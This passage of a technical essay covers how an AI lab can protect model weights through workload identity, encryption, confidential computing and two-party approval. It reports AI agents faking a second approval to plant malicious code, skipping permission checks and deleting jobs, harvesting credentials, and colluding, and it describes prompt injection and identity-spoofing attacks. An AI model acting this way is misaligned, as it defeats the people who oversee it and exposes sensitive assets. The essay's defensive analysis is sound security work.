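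A thief with a stolen orchestration credential could therefore start an approved program but not substitute a different one. To change the program, the thief would need approval from a colleague of the victim. That is a large improvement over a fixed role. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still present Binary Authorization as the way Google verifies where its code came from.

In an emergency, a developer can override the check by giving a justification, which alerts the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Services can also sometimes opt out of the check at deployment. A later scan finds jobs that break the current policy, but it may run only once a day, and it notifies the jobs' owners instead of stopping the jobs. At one gigabit per second, someone could copy the invented lab's checkpoint five times in a day.

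The exception that matters most to an AI lab covers work that doesn't suit human review before deployment. Google gives iteratively developing machine-learning code as a main example and uses "alternative controls" there, which it doesn't describe. Researchers who train and study models change their code many times a day, and many of the jobs they run need weights. The strongest published version of the code check therefore exempts much of the work for which a lab would need it.

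*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the industry task force on RAND's highest security level, proposes stricter controls. It places all systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run, which rules out interactive coding. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note that an attacker might still leak data by combining operations that are each authorized, and that current implementations have no mechanism to prevent this. A signature proves that code went through the lab's process, but its reviewers may not have recognized how an attacker could use it.

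| Design | Thief has the account of one of the 280 | Thief has the account of one of the 20 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role open to all submitters | Every checkpoint the role can read | Every checkpoint the role can read |
| Submitter's token passed to the job | No weights | Every checkpoint that reader can read |
| Workload identity based on namespace and service account | Every checkpoint the identity can read, if the account may create pods there | The same |
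| Identity tied to reviewed code and settings | Use of approved programs, if the account may start them | The same |
| Grant, code and machine all checked | No weights | Use of approved programs on that reader's checkpoints |

The last row combines the others. The person's grant protects against the theft of a submitter's account, and the code check limits what a thief can do with a reader's account.

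### Why a stolen machine still exposes its weights

Someone with full control of a machine running a model may be able to read the weights from memory without contacting the access service, unless the accelerators block the host from reading their memory.

The attacker can also take over the identities of jobs on that machine. Unit 42 researchers demonstrated this with root access to a Kubernetes machine running SPIRE. They first requested another program's identity from the local helper, which rejected the request. The helper identifies programs partly by their control group, the label Linux uses to track which container a process belongs to. The researchers created a fake control group with the other program's name, put their own process in it and repeated the request, and this time they received the identity. They then wrote a tool that collects the identities of all the programs running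 on a machine.

Unit 42 had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, and it requires root access. But SPIRE's design makes this kind of exposure hard to avoid. As Cappos and colleagues explain, the helper fetches in advance the identities of every program the machine may host, so that they remain available if the server goes down. Unit 42 advises organizations to treat every identity assigned to a compromised machine as compromised. The lab's reach graph should therefore include an arrow from each machine to every workload identity it may receive.

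Attestation may not reveal such an attack. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, an accelerator measures its software at startup and signs the result with a hardware-protected key. The access service can then verify that the accelerator is genuine and started with authorized firmware, without trusting the machine around it. But if an attacker breaks in after startup through a flaw in approved software, the startup measurements stay the same and the machine can still pass the check.

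Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Binding a token to a private key and requiring a fresh signature with each request means that a thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the key. Kasselman and colleagues describe several ways to do this, and recommend keeping private keys in protected hardware where it is available. An attacker who controls the machine can still use the key to make requests from there, even if the key can't be copied.

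Short credential lifetimes have the same limit. They help once the attacker loses access to the machine, because any copied credentials soon expire. While the attacker still controls the machine, the job's renewal process supplies new ones.

Two choices about where jobs run reduce the damage. The lab can reserve certain machines for jobs that use weights, so that a thief with an ordinary submitter's account can't run code next to the weights. It can also let each machine receive only the identities of the jobs currently assigned to it. SPIRE can tie an identity to a particular machine, but someone has to update the list of which identities belong on which machine whenever the orchestrator moves a job. On a large cluster with daily hardware failures, the list changes constantly.

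### Why the orchestrator's administrators must not run the access service

Requiring a grant, an approved program and a registered machine gives stronger protection when a different administrator controls each one. If one administrator can set up all three, an attacker needs only that administrator's account to meet every condition.

This is easy to get wrong because the access service is software that has to run somewhere. In Unit 42's demonstration, the SPIRE server ran as a pod in the cluster it served, and the researchers registered a new identity by running a command inside that pod through Kubernetes. A cluster administrator could have done the same. Vega warns that someone who compromises the SPIRE server's database could register their own programs or add their own signing keys to the set that every other program trusts. An access service that accepted those identities would be checking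 them against records the attacker had changed.

Moving the service to other machines is necessary but not sufficient, because it may still rely on the orchestrator for evidence of a job's identity. NVIDIA's authorization service relies on Kubernetes to verify a job's token and uses the submitter's name that the control plane recorded. SPIRE's local helper gets a program's namespace and service account from Kubernetes. An administrator who controls those sources could make a job that copies the weights look like a colleague's training run.

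The lab therefore needs evidence that the orchestrator's administrators cannot produce:

- For the grant, the researcher can sign in to the access service directly, with a hardware security key, and approve a particular run. Automatic restarts of that run can then rely on this approval.
- For the code, the access service can verify the build system's signature itself and compare it with what the hardware measured, instead of trusting that the orchestrator's admission rule did its work.
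- For the machine, the access service can keep its own list of approved hardware and check signatures against the manufacturer's keys.

In Google's published design, Borg's central controller both schedules jobs and issues their certificates, so whoever controls it could presumably issue an identity without consulting Binary Authorization. Google says it tightly controls the components that enforce the Binary Authorization check. The system is mainly meant to stop one employee acting alone, or a thief using one employee's account, from reaching user data, and a well-guarded central controller may be enough for that. A lab that wants its weights to stay protected even if an orchestrator administrator is compromised has to separate job scheduling from certificate issuance.

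OpenAI's organization suggests a similar separation. The team that builds its identity and access systems belongs to the security department and partners with the infrastructure and research groups. But a separate team does not guarantee separate administrator rights. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, its research systems ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with Azure's identity service as the foundation and Kubernetes as the orchestrator. If a lab keeps its orchestrator and access service in one cloud account, that account's administrators can control both. A deployment pipeline that can update both also provides this control.

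### AI agents that submit jobs

AI agents that run experiments need orchestration credentials, and the lab has to decide which identity the agents act under. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes identities for users, for agents and for individual tasks. With a user-level identity, the agent acts as the researcher, which is convenient because it can do everything the researcher can without anyone setting up new permissions.

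An agent that acts as one of the 20 readers also recombines the permissions the lab has just separated, because it can both start jobs and use that reader's grants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that an agent chooses its actions while it runs, based on inputs its developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents. Hidden instructions in a web page or a source file could redirect it, an attack called prompt injection.

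Two agents acting as two researchers could get around the code check, which allows only approved programs to start. A researcher's full rights usually include approving colleagues' code, so one agent could write a program to copy the weights and the other could approve it. The logs would show an ordinary review by two people. Agents have already worked together without permission, as METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

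The number of agents also affects the risk. If each of the 20 readers runs 50 agents with full rights, the lab has 1,020 holders of weight access instead of 20. With 99.9% confidence in each holder, the chance that at least one leaks or misuses the weights rises from 2% to 64%. Before the lab separated job scheduling from weight access, the chance was 26% for its 300 human submitters.

#### Giving an agent less than its user has

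An agent should therefore have its own identity and receive only part of its user's authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has received through delegation. In set notation, with ∩ for what two sets have in common, an agent *a* working for user *u* on task *τ* may use

A(*a*) ∩ A(*u*) ∩ Scope(*τ*)

If A(*a*) never includes weights, the agent can't read them even when it works for someone who can. A(*u*) prevents a researcher without a grant from getting the weights through an agent that has one.

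The existing OAuth token exchange standard can identify both an agent and the user it acts for. The agent presents its own credential with the user's token and receives a new token with the two identities in separate fields, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains. The storage service can then apply a stricter rule to an agent acting for a researcher than to the researcher acting directly.

Identifying an agent does not by itself reduce its permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this point about chains of delegation, in which a user instructs an agent that instructs another agent that calls a tool. The standards can record every link, but no part of the infrastructure calculates a smaller set of permissions at each link. The standards also do not restrict which combinations of permitted actions an agent may take, or account for what it has already done.

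A proposal for Kubernetes has the same problem. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends giving every agent its own service account and short-lived tokens. It also suggests letting an agent impersonate its user when it talks to Kubernetes, under a narrow rule about whom it may impersonate. Kubernetes then applies the user's permissions, and the audit log records both identities. The agent can still do everything the user could, though no more, so a lab that uses impersonation needs a further rule that denies the agent access to weights.

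#### Keeping credentials away from the model

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which carries out the actions the model chooses. Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model have no access to credentials, so that prompt injection cannot make it reveal or misuse them. The surrounding software holds the credentials and makes the requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, MiniScope, which handles an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent a reusable credential.

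This protects credentials only if the agent can't obtain them another way. Coding agents can run commands, often in environments that contain credentials. According to Microsoft (2026), the machine that runs an automated GitHub workflow may receive a token for the code repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing software and keys for outside services. An agent in such a workflow can have a limited identity and still find credentials for a much more powerful one in an environment variable. Agents did essentially this during the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

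It is safer to run agents' code in environments that contain no weights or weight-access credentials. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows models to write and run research experiments, but only in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic says those evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

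An agent can do useful work with a model without being allowed to read its weights. It can send prompts with a query credential, or ask the orchestrator to run a human-reviewed evaluation program on a checkpoint for which the agent's user has a grant. The evaluation job reads the weights under its own identity, and the agent receives the scores. For this to be safe, the program must accept only a limited set of options, because an option to choose the output location or load extra code could make it another confused deputy.

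Standards for this are still unsettled. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and has replaced it with a successor. *AI Identity* reports that a NIST project and industry guidelines both identify the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle.

### The invented lab's new reach

Suppose each of the ten fine-tuning teams includes two of the 20 readers. Each reader has grants for the original checkpoint and their team's fine-tuned checkpoint, a total of 4 TB. Before the change, any job could read all eleven checkpoints, a total of 22 TB. The lab now checks the grant, the code and the machine, reserves separate machines for jobs that use weights, and gives agents no grants.

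| What the attacker has | Reach before | Reach after |
|---|---|---|
| Account of one of the 280 submitters | 22 TB | No weights |
| Account of one of the 20 readers | 22 TB | Approved programs on 4 TB; a copy of 4 TB if the reader may run unreviewed code |
| One machine running a model | 22 TB | 2 TB, or 4 TB during fine-tuning |
| Account of an orchestrator administrator | 22 TB | Every checkpoint in use during the break-in |

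Separating the two identities most reduces the risk from a stolen job submitter's account. The thief can still waste computing time and disrupt other people's jobs, but reaching the checkpoint now requires a further break-in, such as taking over a machine reserved for weights.

For readers, the result depends on how strictly the lab applies the code check. Some of the 20 may be interpretability researchers who write new analysis code every day. If the lab exempts them from review, a thief with one of their accounts can copy 4 TB. Even so, the number of account-shard pairs falls from 300 × 704 = 211,200 to 20 × 128 = 2,560.

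A compromised machine may hold only part of a model. If the lab spreads the model over four machines, each holds about 500 gigabytes, or 16 shards, in memory. But an attacker with root can use the job's identity to request a token for the whole checkpoint, and the request will probably pass all three checks. A fine-tuning job may need to read both the original checkpoint and the new one.

Cluster administrators can still reach any weights in use, because they control every machine that runs a model. If the original model and three fine-tuned ones are in use on a given day, administrators can reach 8 TB, and the total grows as teams load other checkpoints. Separate administration keeps them from requesting the remaining checkpoints directly. But if the access service relies on the orchestrator to identify submitters, they can start approved jobs in the names of all 20 readers, take over the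 machines where those jobs run and collect the full 22 TB.

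## Encrypting weights and controlling who can decrypt them

A storage administrator at the invented lab, or anyone who steals the disks, can copy all 64 shards without contacting the access service. If the lab encrypts the shards before storing them, these copies contain only ciphertext, scrambled data that is useless without a key. Reading the weights then requires both the files and the key, and the lab can control access to each separately.

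### Envelope encryption

Cloud storage commonly uses envelope encryption, which has two layers of keys. The method is standard security engineering, and AI companies have published little about how they apply it to weights. At the invented lab it could work like this:

1. When a training job saves a checkpoint, it generates a random 32-byte data key for each shard and encrypts the shard with it.
2. The job sends the 64 data keys to the key service. The service encrypts them with a wrapping key, which never leaves the service, and returns the results, called wrapped keys.
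3. The job stores the wrapped keys next to the encrypted shards and erases its own copies of the data keys.
4. When another job needs the checkpoint, it fetches the shards and wrapped keys from storage. It sends the wrapped keys to the key service, along with its workload identity.
5. The service checks whether that identity may use the wrapping key. If so, it decrypts (unwraps) the data keys and returns them over an encrypted connection.
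6. The job decrypts the shards in its own memory.

Let *K* be the wrapping key, *wᵢ* the *i*-th shard and *dᵢ* its data key, and write E(*k*, *x*) for *x* encrypted with key *k*. The storage system holds only

E(*dᵢ*, *wᵢ*) and E(*K*, *dᵢ*), for *i* = 1 to 64

Someone who copies all of this still needs *K*, or a key service willing to use *K* on their behalf.

Many key services keep the wrapping key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the encryption internally so the key does not leave it. The module would be far too slow to encrypt 2 TB of weights, so the method uses two layers. The data keys encrypt the weights, and the module encrypts only the 64 data keys, which total 2,048 bytes.

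Default encryption in cloud storage often doesn't stop a thief with a storage token from getting readable weights. The storage service may hold the keys itself and decrypt files automatically for anyone with permission to download them. This encryption still protects the lab if someone steals a disk.

Keys are also much easier to smuggle out than weights. Copying 2 TB of weights takes hours, while 2,048 bytes of keys fit in an email. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave the systems that handle weights. Such a limit could hold back the weights but not the keys. The lab still has to protect the ciphertext, because someone who copied it last year can read it as soon as they get the data keys.

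### If the orchestrator can request the key

Suppose the lab lets the training service account use the wrapping key, so that crashed jobs can restart at night. If the 300 submitters can still run pods as that account, each of them has this path:

orchestration credential → pod → training service account → encrypted shards and data keys → weights

One step in the reach graph now requires both the encrypted weights and the decryption key, but a single account can get both. Encryption prevents the storage administrator from reading the weights but doesn't reduce the access of the 300 people who can submit jobs.

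A lab can also make this mistake in less obvious ways. A team might keep the data keys in a Kubernetes Secret to avoid calling the key service each time. Administrators of the cluster or the cloud account might also control the key service, as with the access service, along with its key policy, which lists who may use each wrapping key. A hardware security module stops people from copying the wrapping key, but it doesn't prevent either problem, because it uses the key for every request that the policy allows.

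The lab must therefore apply the same checks on the grant, the code and the machine before releasing a key. People with no rights over the orchestrator should control the key policy. The lab can require several of them to approve any change, or it can split the wrapping key between them. A thief with an ordinary submitter's account can then get at most the encrypted weights.

A compromised machine remains a problem, because an attacker with root access can read the data keys from memory as well as the weights.

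### Releasing keys only to a verified machine

Confidential computing aims to protect data even from whoever controls the machine. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes key management services that decrypt only for requests from an enclave. The paper sets out design principles, and Anthropic said it was still researching and building the technology.

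On servers with NVIDIA GPUs, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the Intel or AMD processor encrypts, with one or more GPUs attached. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how such a system starts. Combined with a key service, the sequence could look like this:

1. The GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware. The processor starts the confidential VM and records measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the boot software, the operating system and the program.
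2. The VM's driver and the GPU agree on a session key, which encrypts the data that passes between them.
3. The VM creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs the measurements together with the public key, and the GPU signs a report about itself.
4. A verifier checks both signatures against the manufacturers' keys and issues a signed result.
5. The key service compares this result with its lists of approved programs and machines, and checks the researcher's grant. If everything matches, it unwraps the 64 data keys and encrypts them with the VM's public key.
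6. The VM decrypts the data keys and then the shards. It encrypts the weights again with the session key and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory.

The lab can run the verifier itself or use an outside one. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs together. The AI company Cohere uses this service for one of its products. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the verifier also checks that the environment's encryption key is bound to the evidence. Without this check, an attacker could forward genuine evidence from an approved machine, attach their own public key and receive the data keys.

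In this sequence the data keys stay in the confidential VM, and the GPU holds only the session key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the data key, and the CPU passes along ciphertext it can't read. Thiergart and colleagues call for this arrangement at SL5, with the keys stored on the accelerator, where the host machine can't access them. A flaw in the CPU or its software would no longer expose the weights.

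Measurements show which program started, but not whether it is safe to trust with weights. For SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for the code inside the enclave to be specified in advance, signed, and audited to confirm that it does not leak the weights. If an approved VM accepts any Python code a submitter sends, its measurements stay the same whatever that code does. The key service should also check the GPU's settings, because NVIDIA's developer mode leaves encryption on but re-enables performance counters, which can reveal information about what the GPU is processing.

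RAND also recommends generating and storing the encryption key inside the enclave. That is awkward for training, because when a machine fails, its replacement must be able to read the last checkpoint. A service outside the failed machine must therefore be able to supply the key.

The main gain is protection against the orchestrator's administrators, who could previously read any weights in use by taking over the machines. If it works, they can start or stop a confidential VM but cannot read its contents. Cohere's *Security Model* describes this division for its own product, where the infrastructure operator still controls scheduling but customers do not have to trust it with the contents. *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), a news summary, describes a similar NVIDIA design for Kubernetes, which runs each pod in its own isolated VM and releases the model's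 key only after attestation.

Confidential mode also limits access through the baseboard management controllers. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU blocks every management path that could reach a user's data and exposes only basic health information.

### What confidential computing costs in speed

In recent tests, confidential computing reduced the performance of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested the newer B300.

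| Test | GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model with tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | 4 or 8 B200s | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model with unmodified software (Asad and Grunseid) | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Serving a 120-billion-parameter model at about 1.2 requests per second (Yin and Wang) | B300 | 1.1% |
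| Serving models of 26 to 35 billion parameters under heavy load, default settings (Yin and Wang) | B300 | 13–28% |

Employees of companies that develop confidential computing wrote both papers, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. But both papers report that the GPU's arithmetic is hardly slower. Large matrix multiplications on the B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the processor and the GPU, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

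Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One small model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay. Yin and Wang traced the slowdown they measured mainly to small copies of data. The serving software was designed to overlap these copies with other work, but confidential mode forced them to run one at a time. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed.

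The loss also depends on the length of the answer. With 1,024-token prompts, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 14% for 256-token answers but only a few percent for 2,048-token answers. A lab that serves long answers from well-tuned software might barely notice the loss.

Loading a model can be much slower. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model onto one GPU with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader. If the invented lab spread its 2 TB of weights over 32 GPUs, each GPU would load about that much. The default loader would then take almost the full five minutes that the storage token is valid. With the rewritten loader, reading from storage would be the bottleneck.

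Training is the largest gap in the evidence. A 10% loss on a 90-day run would add about ten days, but Asad and Grunseid measured the loss on a single machine and did not test traffic between machines, while frontier training runs use far more GPUs. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues note in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that current work on confidential computing focuses mainly on inference. Experts they consulted ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's security priorities.

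### Where the hardware protection stops

Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell depends on the CPU's enclave both to isolate memory and to verify code, and that commercial products do not claim to resist physical attacks. In describing NVIDIA's position, however, Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic" physical attacks as in scope and sophisticated ones as out of scope. The basic attacks include interposers, which are devices inserted into a connection to record its traffic, and they give the connection to ordinary DDR memory as an example.

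In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech have since placed an interposer between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. SecurityWeek reported that they could also obtain attestation keys and use them to run AI workloads without any enclave protection. The equipment was cheap and available off the shelf, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. The researchers did not have to break into the GPU itself, which illustrates the dependence on the CPU that Thiergart and colleagues describe.

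An attacker with a stolen attestation key could send the key service false evidence of an approved machine and receive the data keys on an unprotected one. Without the lab's own list of approved hardware, the attacker could presumably buy a suitable server, extract its key and pass as a genuine enclave. The list means that the attacker needs physical access to one of the lab's machines, which the cloud company's technicians have if the lab rents its servers.

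Connections between GPUs are another weak point. The older Hopper GPUs don't encrypt traffic to each other in the mode that gives one VM all eight GPUs. Blackwell GPUs do, but Yin and Wang found that on the B300 a user cannot verify the software that sets up the network between GPUs or the tables that route its traffic. The host machine's operator still controls both.

Experts give different accounts of how the GPU protects weights in its memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, whereas Yin and Wang say that the GPU blocks outside access to the memory but does not encrypt its contents. The difference would matter if an attacker could physically tap the memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the lack of public specifications makes the system hard for outsiders to analyze.

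Enclaves also hinder defenders. Gekker and colleagues list several barriers to using enclaves, including uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without inspecting the enclave. If an AI agent misbehaves inside a confidential VM, the lab's responders can see only what the approved software lets out.

### How far one key can reach

In May and June 2023, hackers used one stolen key to break into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several investigators link it to China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concludes that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in.

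Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Anyone who held it could make a valid token in another person's name. The key should not have worked for business or government email, but some systems accepted it because of a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens. It therefore gave its holder access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world.

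Microsoft had also delayed retiring the key, which it had planned to do in March 2021. The company replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

An AI lab has keys that give similarly broad access. If the invented lab protects all eleven checkpoints with one wrapping key, that key can decrypt 704 data keys, which decrypt 22 TB of weights. With a separate wrapping key for each checkpoint, one stolen key would expose only 2 TB.

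The verifier's key for signing attestation results is the closest parallel to Microsoft's key. A thief with the verifier's key could sign results that identify any machine as an approved enclave. If the thief could also forge or steal a researcher's grant, the key service would unwrap the data keys, even though the wrapping key never left its hardware security module. The key service should therefore check what each signing key is allowed to sign, which Microsoft's software failed to do.

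The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, after noticing unusual access in a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. A lab's key service can log every request to unwrap a key, and the security team can compare these requests with the jobs that were running. A request that matches no job would be a strong sign of a forged identity.

### Changing keys after a theft

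By late June, Microsoft had invalidated the stolen key and cleared stored data that might have kept the forged tokens working. The hackers almost immediately switched to phishing, which Microsoft took as a sign that the fix had worked. But they had already downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Revoking access to weights has the same limit. What the lab can still prevent depends on what the thief already has:

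| What the thief has | What the lab can do | Time for one 2 TB copy |
|---|---|---|
| A credential that can request keys, not yet used | Cancel it | Nearly instant |
| The wrapping key, but no wrapped keys or shards | Rewrap the 64 data keys and delete the old wrapped keys | Nearly instant |
| The data keys, but no shards | Re-encrypt the shards with new data keys and delete the old ones | 200 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second |
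| Decrypted weights, or the shards and their data keys | Nothing that recovers them | — |

To rewrap a data key, the key service decrypts it with the old wrapping key and encrypts it with a new one. This is fast because the shards do not change. But a thief who has both the old wrapping key and a copy of the old wrapped keys can recover the data keys, which still open the shards. In that case, the lab has to re-encrypt the weights themselves.

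Re-encrypting all eleven checkpoints would take about 37 minutes, or just under two hours if the lab keeps three copies of each. Finding every copy may take longer, and a forgotten backup stays readable with the old data keys. When OpenAI was rekeying a family of checkpoints, it found one still running days after receiving reports that the whole family was locked.

The lab must also stop any running job it no longer trusts, since that job already has its data keys. If the problem is a flaw in an approved program, the lab must also remove the flawed version from the key service's list. Otherwise, an attacker could start it again and receive the new keys.

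Once the new copies work, the lab can destroy the old wrapping key. Nobody can then read a forgotten backup unless they already have its data key. That includes the lab, so its operations team may want to keep the old key for emergencies. If it does, a thief who gets both the old key and a forgotten backup can still read the weights.

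## Requiring several people, by approval rules or by splitting a key

The invented lab can still lose weights through one person, even with encrypted checkpoints and a separate key service. A thief with a reader's account can run approved programs on 4 TB of weights, and an administrator who can edit the key policy can add any identity to it. The lab can make access depend on two or more people, so that compromising one of them isn't enough.

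Under an approval rule, software blocks a request until someone else approves it. The key stays in one piece and the software controls when it is used, so an attacker who takes over the software can switch off the rule. Alternatively, the lab can split the key into shares so that nobody holds enough to decrypt anything alone. An attacker must then collect enough shares or steal the key while its holders have it reassembled.

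### Approval rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) calls the company's version "two-party control" and compares it to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Under this rule, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models, and said that even young labs without large budgets could implement it.

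By May 2025 Anthropic had automated the rule for access to weights, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. At the invented lab, the same procedure would run like this:

1. A reader asks the access service for the original checkpoint and signs in with a physical security key.
2. The reader gives a justification.
3. A second person approves or rejects the request at the time the reader makes it.
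4. If the second person approves, the access service records a grant that expires automatically.

A thief who has only the reader's password fails at step 1. A thief who has taken over the reader's laptop while the reader is signed in may get as far as step 3, where the attack depends on the second person. Anthropic also expects the rule to help its security team, which has less to watch when fewer accounts have access at any moment.

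OpenAI's AccessManager requires several approvals for access to weight storage, and its grants expire unless the employee renews them. The service also handles requests for many other resources. Each resource has a policy that defines who may approve access, and the service sends requests to those people for a decision. Policies can be stricter for more sensitive resources. OpenAI did not specify the number of approvers or the length of a grant in its June 2024 account.

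AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest roles. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested a specific role that gave access to it, so that fewer people would request broad roles that also gave access to many other resources. Because the model could suggest the wrong role, OpenAI had people check the choice when an employee made the request, and again at the approval step if the role's policy required several approvers.

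Later accounts add little. Anthropic still listed approval by a second employee among its main controls on weights in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and again in a later report on Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld part of the description in both, for public safety in the first and to protect intellectual property in the second. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's next report, lists two-party approval among ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether two-party approval is one of the six.

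### Who may approve

Limiting who may approve requests can make an attacker much less likely to control an approver. Suppose an attacker has one reader's account and a 5% chance of also controlling any other given account. If any of the other 19 readers may approve requests, the chance that the attacker controls at least one approver is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. With two named approvers, it is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. A short list need not cause long delays. If each of the two approvers is away 10% of the time, at least one is available 99% of the time.

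The rule also helps against dishonest employees. With 99.9% confidence in each of the 20 readers, there is a 2% chance that at least one would leak the weights, but only about a 0.02% chance that at least two would, and those two would also have to find each other. This calculation treats the readers as independent and assumes that honest approvers notice bad requests, which is optimistic.

### Getting around the approval software

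Several people at a lab usually have power over the software that enforces an approval rule:

- An administrator of the service can change the policy so that one approval is enough.
- Someone who can write to the service's database can insert a grant that nobody approved.
- Someone who can deploy code to the service can remove the check.
- An administrator of the cloud account can give a job access to storage directly, without using the approval service.

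A lab can require two people for these actions too. OpenAI required approval from several parties before anyone could merge code into the branch from which it deployed research infrastructure, and it restricted who could create or start the deployment pipelines. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes in repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and developers must sign their changes cryptographically. But anyone who holds an account that can set up or repair the approval system can bypass all of its rules, unless several people jointly control that account.

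Software that compares account names also can't tell whether two accounts belong to two people. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, it used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change. This would be harder inside a lab, which issues its own accounts, than in a public project, where anyone can register. An administrator who can create accounts could still do it, as could an agent with two employees' credentials. The lab can bar agents from approving anything and accept approvals only from people who touch a hardware security key.

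Labs also make exceptions on purpose. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, with other controls to compensate. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work it still had to do.

An approval rule for weights would fail if old settings could switch it off. Permission checks failed this way in an incident at Anthropic, though it involved jobs rather than weights. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's own old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls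 that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

### Approvals without scrutiny

An honest approver who clicks "approve" without looking is nearly as useful to an attacker as a dishonest one. Anthropic has evidence of this from its own staff, who review many of the commands its coding agent proposes. The company judged these reviews weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought reviewers likely stop being careful because almost all reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

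People who approve weight access probably take more care than people who review routine commands, but they also rarely see anything malicious. If the invented lab's 20 readers each make two requests a day over 250 working days, the lab handles 10,000 requests a year. Sharing the approvals equally, each reader would review 500 of them. If one request a year in the whole lab is malicious, each reader would see one about once every 20 years.

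Let *a* be the chance that the attacker controls the approver, and *r* the chance that an honest approver passes a malicious request. The request then succeeds with probability

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

With *a* at 5% and *r* at 50%, the attacker succeeds 52.5% of the time. Halving *a* lowers this only to 51%, while halving *r* lowers it to 29%. The lab would therefore gain more by getting approvers to read requests than by making their accounts harder to steal. Adding a second approver helps less if each assumes the other has checked the request.

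The easiest way to improve approvals is to ask for them less often. The access service can handle routine runs of reviewed programs automatically, leaving people to judge the unusual requests. It can also show the approver which program will read which checkpoint and where the output will go, because a free-text justification is easy to invent. When a request is to copy weights elsewhere, the approver can phone the employee whose account made it. The call exposes a stolen account, since the real employee never made the request, but it doesn't catch a dishonest employee with a plausible story.

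Rank can weaken approvals too, because people find it hard to refuse their manager. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders as senior as the chief executive. A second approver who reports to the chief executive offers little protection against that person, and neither does a split key if all its holders report to the chief executive.

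### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

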